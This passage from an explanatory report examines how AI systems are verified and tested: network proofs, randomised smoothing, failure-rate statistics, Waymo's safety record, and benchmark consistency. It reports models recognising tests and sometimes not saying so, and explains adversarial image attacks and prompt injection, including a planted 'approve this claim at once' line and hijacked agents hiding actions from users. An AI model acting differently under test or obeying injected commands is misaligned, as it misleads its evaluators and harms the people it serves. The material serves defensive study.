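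Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify, though this makes it somewhat less accurate. On the 32-by-32-pixel images, one such classifier labelled 84% of the test images correctly, and verification showed that 66% were both labelled correctly and safe from changes of up to 2/255. For changes of up to 8/255, the corresponding figures for a network of the same design were 57% and 35%. These results fall far short of what a safety engineer needs if the required error rate is one in a billion.

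### Language models and weather

Text adds another difficulty because a prompt is a sequence of separate words or word fragments, called tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ texts of 20 tokens, and a verifier that treats the model as a black box may have to try them all. Proving something about every letter a claimant might send would require a set X with much more structure, such as all letters that fit a certain grammar.

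The sentence filters in the table get around this by using a separate language model to turn each sentence into a list of numbers, which defines a point. The developers generate rewordings of a sentence, draw a box around the resulting points, and check whether the small filter gives every point in the box the same label. The proof covers only the filter, not the much larger model that produced the numbers. A counterexample may be a point that matches no sentence, so the 662 refutations aren't necessarily 662 sentences that fool the filter.

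In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) applied a similar idea to GPT-2, a language model from 2019. They represented each word by a region containing all its synonyms, and proved bounds on how far a simplified replacement for one layer could differ from the original. They treated each layer separately because verifiers do not yet scale to the whole model. Even a verifier that did scale could not prove that GPT-2 is robust to synonyms, because replacing one word with a synonym changed its next-word prediction in 21% of cases. The National Academies committee concluded that it is not feasible to scale up existing methods to give meaningful safety guarantees for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind systems such as the benefits-office agent.

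For the obstacle detector, the committee objected that the changes that matter most on the road, such as rain or low sun, are not small independent changes to each pixel. This objection would remain even if verifiers were fast enough. The committee suggested training a generator to produce such changes and then verifying the generator and the detector together. The obstacle images in the table follow this approach. Four numbers control the surroundings and one sets the distance to the vehicle ahead, so the verifier has five inputs to cover instead of thousands of pixels. The result holds for every image the generator can produce from the chosen ranges, so it doesn't cover a wet windscreen if the generator never produces one.

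A proof about a network also has to relate to what the whole machine is meant to do. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes an underwater vehicle that follows pipes by sonar. Its engineers verified both the networks that interpret the sonar images and parts of the loop from sensing to steering. They relied on simulation to validate their models. During the mission, they recalculated where the vehicle might go as conditions changed.

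### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing works on much larger networks because it never looks inside them. Instead of classifying an image once, the system makes many copies, adds random noise to each, and returns the label that the network gives most often. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ (sigma). If the network gives the winning label with probability at least p, the system's answer cannot change for any image within distance

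*R = σΦ⁻¹(p)*

of the original. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean below which a fraction p of a bell curve lies. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99 it is about 2.33, so R is about 1.16.

The formula comes from the worst case. Among all networks that return the winning label with probability p, the most fragile has a flat boundary between that label and the rest, at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from the image. As the image moves towards the boundary, the probability of the winning label falls, reaching one half at the boundary. For any other network with the same p, the answer stays the same over at least that distance.

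Distance here means the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values, where black is 0 and white is 1. Within a radius of 1.16, one value can change from black to white, or all 150,528 values of a standard test image can each change by about three quarters of one brightness step out of 255.

The method takes a lot of computation because the system has to estimate p by sampling. If the network gives 1,000 noisy copies the same label, p is at least 0.993 at 99.9% confidence, and the radius R is 1.23 for σ = 0.5. If it gives 100,000 copies the same label, R rises only to 1.91, so a hundred times the computation increases the radius by about half. A vehicle that needs an answer within a fraction of a second cannot run its network 100,000 times per frame.

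Adding more noise gives larger radii, but it also lowers accuracy because the network has to recognise objects through the noise. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, trained a classifier for ImageNet photographs with σ = 0.5. It labelled 57% of unaltered images correctly, compared with about 76% normally for the same type of network, and they could certify a radius of 1 for only 37%. The certificate applies only to the averaged system and has a small chance of being wrong because it relies on sampling. It also covers changes in pixel values, so rain is as much of a problem for it as for the exact methods.

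### Proofs about the software around a network

Ordinary software has become far easier to verify. In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal verification company, announced that the language model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Such proofs used to take years of expert work, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). The usual benchmark is seL4, the core of an operating system. Verifying its 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof (*AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale*, 2025). Claude's proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026).

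The project started from fuzz tests, which feed a program many random inputs to see whether it crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz service already ran such tests on all these libraries. The researchers turned each test into a formal statement about every input instead of a random sample. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs show the compiled program exits normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion. The proofs cover 239 entry points in the libraries and assume a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them, according to OpenNET (2026), a Russian software news site.

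Nobody has to read a proof of 180 million lines to trust it, because a small program called a proof checker checks every step and rejects any that doesn't follow. Kleppmann argues in *Prediction* (2025) that this makes writing proofs an ideal task for language models, since a model whose proof is invalid has to try again. Most neural-network verifiers still lack a proof checker.

The comparison with seL4 makes the new work look slightly more impressive than it is. The seL4 proof established that the code does what its specification requires, whereas a library that never crashes may still return wrong answers. Claude did prove the stronger kind of result in at least one case, showing that the Linux kernel's code for a common compression format follows the published standard. Even allowing for the difference, the cost has fallen sharply.

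The libraries were easier to verify than the networks, even though inputs of up to 64 megabytes form a far larger set than the images within 1/255 of a photograph. Programmers write code with a purpose that a proof can use. If a loop stops before the end of a block of memory, one short argument covers every input, however long. Nobody has found a way to extract such an argument from the weights of a trained network, so the verifier has to work through cases.

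Software proofs therefore help the benefits office with everything except the model's decisions. A proof of the PDF reader's code can rule out an attack in which a claimant sends a PDF that exploits a memory error to take over the office's computer. If the PDF instead contains the sentence "approve this claim at once", a verified reader will correctly pass that sentence to the model, which might obey it. Likewise, the obstacle detector could miss a cyclist even if engineers had proved that its code carries out every multiplication correctly.

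These proofs may be most useful for the hard limits on what an agent can do. For example, a rule that letters go only to addresses on the claimant's record depends on a few lines of ordinary code and a database. If engineers prove that code correct, and the agent has no other way to send a letter, the rule holds whatever the model writes.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to extend this kind of assurance to the effects of AI systems on the world. The approach has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or a proven upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

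People could avoid having to verify a trillion-parameter network by having a powerful AI system design a simpler controller and write the proof for it. A small, trusted program would then check the proof. This part of the proposal was largely speculative when it appeared, but Claude's software proofs make it much more plausible.

The main objection, made by Dickson (2024) in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, is that a proof applies to the symbols in a world model, and nobody can prove that the model matches the physical world. The software proofs avoid most of this problem because their "world" is a processor, which engineers built to follow a written description. A street has no such description, so a proof that the vehicle never hits a pedestrian would depend on assumptions about brakes, road surfaces, how people move and how they look to a camera. One false assumption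 could make the proof worthless.

Proponents reply that a world model can predict a range of outcomes instead of an exact one, and the proof then holds as long as reality stays within that range. Instead of assuming that the vehicle brakes at 6 metres per second squared, engineers could allow for any value down to 1.5, the figure for ice used earlier. The proof would then be valid on ice, but for a vehicle that detects a pedestrian 40 metres away and takes one second to respond, it would only be possible at speeds up to about 34 km/h. Proponents also want the running system to compare the model's predictions with its sensor readings, and to hand control to a simpler verified controller when the two don't match. And they point out that every safety argument relies on assumptions about the world, which are at least written down in a formal model, where others can challenge them.

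This is a good answer for braking, because engineers can measure how vehicles slow down on different surfaces and add a margin. It is weaker for the camera, because nobody knows how to define a range that is sure to include every way a pedestrian might look, and if the detector misses someone, the sensors may report nothing that conflicts with the model. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) accepts this limit. It proposes using language and vision models to help build explicit world models, treating those as "assurance boundaries rather than unquestionable ground truth", and having the perception component report "unknown" when its assumptions fail. Engineers would still need road tests to find out how often the component reports a clear road when someone is standing in it.

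## Testing a system and working out what the results show

Testers count how often a system fails in a set of trials, and engineers have to infer from that count how often it will fail in use. A test with no failures is easy to misread because it is compatible with a range of failure rates.

Suppose the system fails on any one trial with probability p, and that the trials are independent. The probability of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this probability to 5% and solve for p:

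*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.*

When a system completes n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the true rate were higher, a run with no failures would occur less than one time in twenty. One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n.

The bound shrinks only in proportion to the number of trials, so very low failure rates take a long time to demonstrate. Showing that a system meets a requirement of one failure in a billion hours takes about three billion hours of failure-free testing, or 342,000 years. Testing a thousand copies in parallel would still take 342 years.

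Language models have the same problem because people use them so often. If a model passes 10,000 test prompts without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. At 100 million uses a day, that rate would mean 30,000 failures a day. Lowering this upper limit to one failure a day would take 300 million test prompts without a failure.

The true failure rate may be far below the bound, and engineers may have other reasons to think so, such as a proof about part of the system. Without such reasons, a clean test record gives little assurance. Someone who starts out treating every failure rate as equally likely, and then sees n trials without a failure, should put the chance that the next n will also be free of failures at only about 50%.

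### Accuracy per image and failures per hour

The National Academies committee contrasts 97.0% accuracy on ImageNet with an error rate of one in a billion, but these are different quantities. The first is the share of photographs classified correctly. The committee gives no unit for the second, but in aviation the usual unit is failures per flight hour.

To estimate how often a detector's errors will cause harm, engineers need to know how the errors cluster as well as how frequent they are. A detector that examines 30 frames a second makes 108,000 judgments an hour, and if 3% are wrong, that is 3,240 errors. Most would do no harm, and a missed pedestrian matters mainly if the detector goes on missing them. Misses in successive frames are not independent, because a dark coat that hides someone in one frame will probably hide them in the next. Ten misses in a row are therefore more likely than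 they would be if misses were independent, when the chance would be less than one in a quadrillion.

The 97.0% is also weaker evidence than it looks. The committee took it from a 2019 paper on a network called EfficientNet. The figure appears to be top-five accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the network's top five. The network's top-ranked label was correct about 84% of the time.

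The camera is still inadequate on its own, and the committee's advice to add other sensors still makes sense. Suppose the camera misses one pedestrian in 10,000 and a radar independently misses one in 10,000. Both would then miss the same person once in 100 million, and engineers could support each sensor's miss rate with about 30,000 trials without a miss. But if 1% of the camera's misses have a cause that also makes the radar miss, both will miss the same person about once in a million. To show that shared causes are rarer than that, engineers have to test the two sensors together, which again takes a huge number of trials.

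### What driverless miles have established

Cars are a favourable case for testing because the usual benchmark is the human driver. In 2013 the United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles, or about one per 3.7 million hours at 25 miles an hour. It also had 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), written for the RAND Corporation, a US policy research institute, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel before their safety could be compared with these rates.

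| What the miles have to show, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, if no failures occur | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% below the human rate, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

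The figure of 275 million miles comes from the same formula as the rule of three. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance, and about 500 years to cover the 11 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not show by test-driving alone that their cars were safe before releasing them.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that estimates of this kind rely on a bell-curve approximation that is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. This doesn't affect the figure of 275 million miles, which doesn't use the approximation, and it hardly affects the 11 billion, because a fleet would have about 99 deaths over that distance. But it matters a great deal for a fleet that is much safer than human drivers. If the fleet's true death rate were 80% lower, Kalra and Paddock's formula would require only 177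 million miles, which can't be right because even a perfect record requires 275 million. An exact calculation gives about 580 million miles. Human drivers would have about 6.3 deaths over that distance, so two or fewer would be good evidence that the fleet is safer, and a fleet with the 80% lower rate would have an 87% chance of that result.

Driving that distance is now feasible. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Quartz (2026) put the total at just over 220 million at the end of March, so Waymo was adding about 50 million miles a quarter. At that pace it would pass 580 million around the end of 2027.

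The evidence on injuries is already strong. Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82%. That is roughly 183 crashes instead of 1,024, a difference far too large to be chance. The human figure includes a correction for the 32% of injury crashes that people do not report to the police, but without it the reduction would still be about 74%. Waymo did the analysis itself, though it used published methods and lets anyone download the data. The comparison covers all human drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, so it does not show how Waymo compares with a sober, attentive driver.

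Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths, because it has not driven far enough to detect a difference. At the national rate, human drivers would have had only about three deaths over the same distance. Waymo found 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death, about 3 instead of 58. This makes a large reduction in deaths likely if deaths fall in proportion to serious injuries. But a rare fault that nearly always killed someone would barely change the injury figures.

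The record also combines many versions of Waymo's software. A new version could be worse than the old one, and it starts with no miles. If it doubled the rate of injury crashes, it would have about five in its first 4 million miles, compared with about three for the old one, and chance could easily produce that difference. To use the earlier miles as evidence that the new version is safe, engineers have to assume that the update did not make the software less safe, which is a risky assumption for a retrained network. Waymo therefore assesses each new release separately before using it.

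The inference is also weaker when the cars drive on new roads. Quartz notes that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, and none of Waymo's main cities gets much snow. The comparison also excludes freeways, and California barred Waymo's driverless cars from them in November 2026.

### When use differs from the test

The rule of three assumes that the trials are a random sample of the situations the system will meet in use. Suppose the obstacle detector misses 0.1% of pedestrians by day and 2% at dusk. If 5% of the test images show dusk, the detector's miss rate in testing is about 0.2%. In December, when perhaps 30% of its driving is at dusk, the rate rises to about 0.7%, although the network has not changed.

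Distribution shift is manageable when only the mix of conditions changes, because engineers can test the system in each condition separately and recalculate the overall result for the new mix. The National Academies committee wants public data sets that make this routine. Each would divide a task into scenarios and include a rating of the possible harm in each one, and developers would have to keep the risk below a limit across a range of mixes. However, a network trained to cope with every mix may become very cautious and perform poorly in ordinary conditions.

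A condition missing from the test altogether is a harder problem. When a new kind of electric scooter appears on the streets, reweighting old results cannot show whether the detector recognises its rider. Similarly, when the law changes, old results cannot show how the benefits-office agent will handle claimants' messages about rules that did not exist when the office tested it.

A partial remedy is for the network to report how uncertain it is. In conformal prediction, it returns a set of labels instead of one, and engineers use a separate batch of examples to work out how large the set must be to contain the right label 99% of the time. The guarantee fails if new images stop resembling those examples, so engineers have to keep recalibrating. They can do this for a network that predicts where a cyclist will go, because they can compare each prediction with the cyclist's actual path a few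 seconds later. When a detector overlooks a pedestrian, they have no correct answer to compare with its output unless another sensor picks up the person.

### What a benchmark score leaves out

Developers often test language models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. If some of the questions were in the training data, the score partly measures memory. A model that can solve 80% of unfamiliar questions but has memorised the answers to 20% of the benchmark would score 84%. Outsiders can rarely check for this contamination because they cannot see most developers' training data.

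Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tried to avoid the problem by writing new questions and keeping 432 of the 544 private. The questions are meant to be easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that are not steaming. Even simple questions were hard to write well. The researchers discarded 115 of the 251 groups of questions that had passed a check with human volunteers, mostly because of ambiguous wording, wrong reference answers or variants that changed the task. A benchmark that has not been audited this way may contain many errors.

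The benchmark measures whether a model is right every time, which a single score hides. Its questions come in 136 families of four that require the same skill but differ in details. Kelly and colleagues put each question to 18 models six times. If a model answers correctly c times out of six, the probability that four attempts drawn from those six are all correct is

*C(c, 4) / C(6, 4),*

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Five correct answers out of six give 5/15, or one third. Multiplying the results for the four questions gives the probability that all 16 attempts at a family succeed.

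| Model | Correct on a single try | Correct on all 16 tries at a family |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% |

The top five models averaged 85.8% on the stricter measure. Some drop is inevitable, since a system that fails 1% of the time has a 15% chance of failing at least once in 16 independent attempts. Averaged over all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed every time, and the rest from questions it sometimes got right.

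Among the 12 leading models, between 61% and 85% of the families with any failure had failures on only one of the four questions. Testers therefore can't assume that a model that passes one version of a question will pass the others. But different models often failed on the same question, and in one family 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Using a second model to check the first may therefore help less than one would expect from multiplying their error rates.

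Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers, and more computation did little to help. Reducing Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low lowered its consistency score by 42 percentage points on mathematical and algorithmic tasks but by only 3 on vision tasks.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so the failure rates do not predict how often these models fail in ordinary use. The rates also do not show that models are less reliable than people. The volunteers answered 90.8% of the original question in each family correctly, less than the leading models scored on a single try, and nobody tested the volunteers for consistency.

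### Models that recognise a test

A language model may behave differently in a test than in use because something in the prompt indicates that it is a test. In that case, adding more prompts of the same kind does not help show how the model will behave in use. Brake tests don't have this problem, because a brake behaves the same way on a test bench as on the road, apart from physical differences that engineers can measure.

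In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model up to five questions about each one, such as whether the interaction served a real need or was an assessment. They scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing gives 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. Among the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, each company's newest scored highest, so newer models may well do better.

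The measurement is not very precise. The choice of questions could lower a model's score by up to 0.08, and every model rated conversations written by Claude models as more like real use than those written by GPT or Gemini models. The measurement also shows only what a model can do when asked, not whether it would consider the matter unprompted.

Developers find that models often recognize when they are being tested. According to Li and colleagues, the share of runs in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test rose from 20% to 80% during its training. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 recognized tests at significant rates and did not always say so in its written reasoning. Anthropic also found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being in a test significantly more often than earlier models.

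The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers added thoughts about being tested to a model's reasoning, or removed them. This changed how often models took covert actions in one experiment, but had at most a small effect on the answers of open-weight models in another. Other researchers altered models' internal states directly and found effects that differed in size and direction from model to model.

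Assessors have to decide how far to trust their results before researchers settle the question. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

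Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, and mistakes 20% of test prompts for real use. If it gets through 10,000 test prompts without a failure, only 2,000 of them count as evidence of how it behaves in real use. The upper bound on its failure rate then rises from 3 in 10,000 to 15 in 10,000. At 100 million uses a day, that allows up to 150,000 failures a day instead of 30,000. If the model recognises every test prompt, the test results give no upper bound on its failure rate in real use.

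Tests built from real conversations may be harder for models to recognize. OpenAI researchers proposed removing the last reply from a real conversation and having the model under test write a new one. Li and colleagues found that this leaves traces of the model that wrote the original. Even when they replaced the last nine messages, the original model's identity affected how test-like the conversation seemed. Researchers can also look inside a model for signs that it recognizes a test, but those signs need careful interpretation.

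### Estimating failures too rare to observe

If a failure is too rare to appear in an ordinary test, engineers can break its probability into parts that they can measure. The failure rate is the sum, over all scenarios, of how often each scenario occurs multiplied by how often the system fails in it:

*failure rate = Σ (rate of scenario) × (probability of failure in that scenario).*

Suppose traffic records show that a child runs out from behind a parked van once every million miles. Engineers simulate 1,000 such events, and the vehicle stops in time in all of them. By the rule of three, the vehicle fails to stop in time in at most 0.3% of these events, so this cause produces at most 3 failures per billion miles. Supporting the same claim with ordinary driving would take a billion miles without such a failure.

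Waymo used a related method to study deaths. It reconstructed fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in the place of each driver in a simulator. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about the ways human drivers cause deaths, which include speeding and drink-driving. The method cannot reveal kinds of fatal crash that only a machine would cause, because it reconstructs only crashes that human drivers have had.

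Any list of scenarios has the same weakness, because a scenario that nobody thought of adds nothing to the sum, however often it happens. The other terms are uncertain too, since traffic records may be wrong about how often children run out, and a simulator may show a child more clearly than a real camera would. Engineers can check the simulator by recreating common events, such as ordinary hard braking, and comparing the results with road data, but they have much less data to compare for rare events. The frequencies also apply only to chance events, because an attacker does not pick scenarios at random.

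For the benefits-office agent, testers could write many examples of a rare kind of letter, such as a claim from someone whose relative has stolen their identity, and weight the results by how often such letters arrive.

### Testing an agent over a whole task

An agent can fail through a sequence of steps that each look reasonable. If the benefits-office agent takes 40 steps to process a claim and gets each one right 99.9% of the time, it completes about 96% of claims without an error. But it may notice and correct an early mistake, or build on it and make things worse, so testing the steps separately can make the agent seem more or less reliable than it is.

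Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Component Testing*, reviewed 262 papers on how to validate such systems. They conclude that testers need to examine whole runs in realistic conditions, and that one correct run is not enough because the same starting point can lead to different sequences of actions. Of the papers, 105 mainly concerned how agents behave, but only 14 dealt with whether a result remains valid over time. These counts do not measure how good the methods are, but they suggest that researchers have neglected the second problem.

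The office could build a copy of its systems, fill it with invented claimants, and let the agent process their claims. NIST (2026) built a similar replica of Google's office software to test agents' security, and used language models to generate thousands of files for it. The office's testers would then compare the final database with the correct one. They would also have to check the log for files that the agent had no reason to open, and for attempts to cheat, which NIST has studied on standard evaluations.

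Such tests are expensive, so they tend to include few trials. Suppose the office runs 300 complete cases and finds no serious error. The error rate could still be 1%, which would mean 100 bad decisions a month if the office handles 10,000 claims a month. Repeating the same cases helps to measure consistency but adds little variety. *EarthRecord* (2026), a benchmark of questions about land changes visible from satellites, gave models three attempts at each of 226 questions. Claude Opus 5.5 was right all three times on 193 questions and once or twice on 13. GPT-6 Luna was right all three times on 42 and once or twice on 100. A single run would have overstated the number of questions that either model could answer dependably.

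The agent's behaviour can also change over time, which makes it harder to test. If the agent keeps notes from earlier cases, a wrong note made in January could affect hundreds of decisions by June, and a test that starts with an empty memory would not show this. Updates to the model or the office's database can change the agent's behaviour after the test too. Testers can simulate months of work in a few days, but they have to invent the claimants' replies, and real claimants will write things the testers did not expect.

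The office can get better evidence by running the agent alongside its staff for a trial period. The agent drafts a decision on every claim, and an officer who has not seen the draft makes the decision that counts. Because the letters are real, they arrive in their usual proportions and contain little that would suggest a test. If the agent made no serious errors in 100,000 claims, the upper bound on its serious error rate would be 3 in 100,000. Kalra and Paddock recommended pilot studies for driverless cars because other tests would leave too much uncertainty.

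This kind of trial still has gaps. Officers make mistakes too, so someone has to investigate every case where the agent and the officer disagree, and errors that both make will go unnoticed. Also, because the agent's letters are never sent, the office would learn how the agent answers a claimant's first letter, but not what it does after three more in which the claimant objects to something it wrote.

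## Defending against inputs that make a system do the wrong thing

Ordinary failure rates say little about adversarial examples, because an attacker searches for the inputs that a system gets wrong.

Suppose an attacker wants the obstacle detector to overlook a pedestrian in an image x whose correct label is y. The attacker looks for a change δ (delta) to the pixel values that solves this problem:

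*maximise L(f(x + δ), y), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i.*

Here f is the network, L is the training loss, and ε limits each change to a size too small for a person to notice. The attacker uses much the same calculation as training, but adjusts the image instead of the parameters and raises the loss instead of lowering it.

A toy detector shows how tiny changes can add up. It multiplies each of the camera's six million values by a weight, adds the results, and reports a pedestrian if the total is above zero. Suppose every weight is either 0.001 or −0.001, and an image of a pedestrian scores 5. An attacker lowers every value with a positive weight by 1/255, one brightness step, and raises the others by the same amount. Each change lowers the score by only about 0.000004, but 1.3 million of them would be enough to bring it below zero. All six million lower it by about 23.5, so the detector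 reports a clear road.

Random changes of the same size would typically move the score by about 0.01, because the increases and decreases nearly cancel. A detector can therefore work well with a noisy camera and still be easy to attack.

Many real networks, though not linear, respond almost linearly to small changes in their input. The attacker works out which way to move each pixel value, takes a small step, and repeats the calculation. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) note in *The Attacker Moves Second* that algorithms of this kind, which need little computation, break defences for image classifiers far more effectively than any human could.

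An attacker on a street usually can't edit the camera's pixels, but can put stickers on a barrier. The stickers have to keep working as the vehicle approaches and the light changes, which makes the attack harder to carry out. But they change a small area of the image by a large amount, so a defence against tiny changes may not stop them. Radar helps because a printed pattern barely alters a radar echo.

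### Adversarial training

The main defence is to attack the network while training it. Developers look for parameters θ (theta) that keep the loss low even after the worst allowed change to each image:

*minimise over θ the average of max L(f_θ(x + δ), y), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε.*

In adversarial training, developers compute an attack on the current network for each batch of images, then train the network to give the altered images their correct labels. They have to compute new attacks each time because the network keeps changing. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) compares methods that use ten-step attacks, which make training take roughly eleven times as much computation. Training for longer can also reduce accuracy on attacked test images, which in one of the paper's examples peaked partway through training and then fell significantly.

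Developers could save money by preparing a fixed set of attacks in advance, but Nasr and colleagues say that networks trained this way quickly fail against new attacks. Computing the attacks during training makes networks robust, but only to the kinds of change that the training covered.

The usual benchmark is RobustBench, which ranks classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten categories. It lets an attacker change each pixel value by up to 8/255. According to *VanillaBench* (2026), RobustBench lists 98 robust models under this rule and tests each with AutoAttack, which combines four attacks. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the network still labels it correctly after all four attacks.

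Carlini reproduces an older version of the ranking, in which the leading network correctly labelled 93.27% of unaltered images and 71.07% of attacked ones. A 2024 network by Bartoldson and colleagues raised these figures to about 94% and 74%, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists it first. The best network therefore mislabels about a quarter of attacked images, although the images are tiny and there are only ten categories.

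When nobody is attacking, the robust network also makes at least six times as many mistakes as the best conventional classifiers, which label more than 99% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Adversarial training may not cause the whole difference, because such comparisons mix networks of different designs, as *VanillaBench* points out. An engineer choosing a detector would still have to weigh more misses in ordinary use against fewer misses under attack.

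The 74% is also an upper limit, since a fifth attack might succeed where the first four failed. Verifiers avoid this problem by proving that no allowed change to an input causes an error, but the provable network described earlier reached only 35% at the same ε.

### Commands inside a claimant's letter

The benefits-office agent is exposed to prompt injection because a language model receives instructions and data as one undifferentiated sequence of tokens, as Rijo (2026) describes in *Explaining prompt injection*. Here, that sequence includes the office's instructions, the claimant's file and the letter. Developers put special markers around trusted instructions and train the model to prioritize those instructions, but the markers are tokens too, so this doesn't guarantee that the model will follow only the office's instructions.

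Databases have had a similar problem. Programs send commands to a database in a language called SQL. If a program builds a command by pasting in whatever a user typed into a form, a user who types a fragment of SQL can change what the command does. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command first, with a gap where the user's text belongs. The database interprets the command before it receives the text, then treats the text only as data. This protection is complete and doesn't depend on recognising an attack.

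Researchers have tried to make language models separate instructions from data, as databases can. A defence called StruQ ("structured queries") trains a model to take instructions from one part of its input and treat the other part as data. Nasr and colleagues defeated it in every case they tested. Separating the text makes an attack less likely to work but does not rule it out, because a language model relies on learned tendencies rather than a database's fixed rules for what counts as a command.

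Even perfect separation would leave a problem that databases don't have, because the office wants letters to affect what the agent does, whereas a name on a form never needs to change the database command that contains it. If a claimant writes "please pay my benefit into my new account", the agent should usually arrange it, but the same sentence is an attack if someone else wrote the letter. Many of the successful attacks in Nasr and colleagues' study weren't obviously harmful and didn't clearly try to override the user's instructions.

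The comparison with SQL therefore works best for narrow pieces of data. Ordinary software can check that a date of birth is a date and put it in the right field, but no such check exists for a paragraph explaining why someone missed an appointment.

### How often attacks succeed

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. In each of the 41 scenarios, an agent did a routine job while the participant controlled part of one thing it read, such as an email, a web page or a code file. The UK government's AI Security Institute helped design the scenarios, and staff from the institute and its US counterpart were among the paper's co-authors.

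In one scenario, a user asked the agent to check for urgent emails. The attacker wanted the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In most scenarios, an attempt counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and hid it from the user. A program checked the action, and a language model judged the agent's reply.

The success rate ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In some ways the test was easier for attackers than real life, because participants could see the conversation and knew which action to aim for. But the averages include clumsy attempts by beginners and exclude attempts in which the agent took the harmful action but failed to hide it. Counting those, Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, nearly twice its official rate.

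The rates also don't show how many of the scenarios were open to attack. Participants found at least one successful attack on Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds, and on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. One group of nearly identical texts worked in 21 scenarios. Attacks that worked on Claude Opus 4.5 also succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. An attacker who wants to defraud the benefits office could therefore develop a letter on another system before sending it.

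Gray Swan, the company that ran the competition, has since built a benchmark from about 1,800 attacks that transfer well between models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 puts the chance of a successful attack at 0.1% with one attempt per scenario and 1.0% within 15 attempts. OpenAI reports 8.5% within 15 attempts for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

These results are much better than a year earlier, but they depend on which attacks are in the benchmark. The Decoder reported that attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time. Anthropic's September figure for the same model is 4.8%, after the company added 670 attacks and nine scenarios to its report. Part of the increase may come from another change to the test, which now lets safety filters pass some requests to an older model.

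### The arithmetic of persistence

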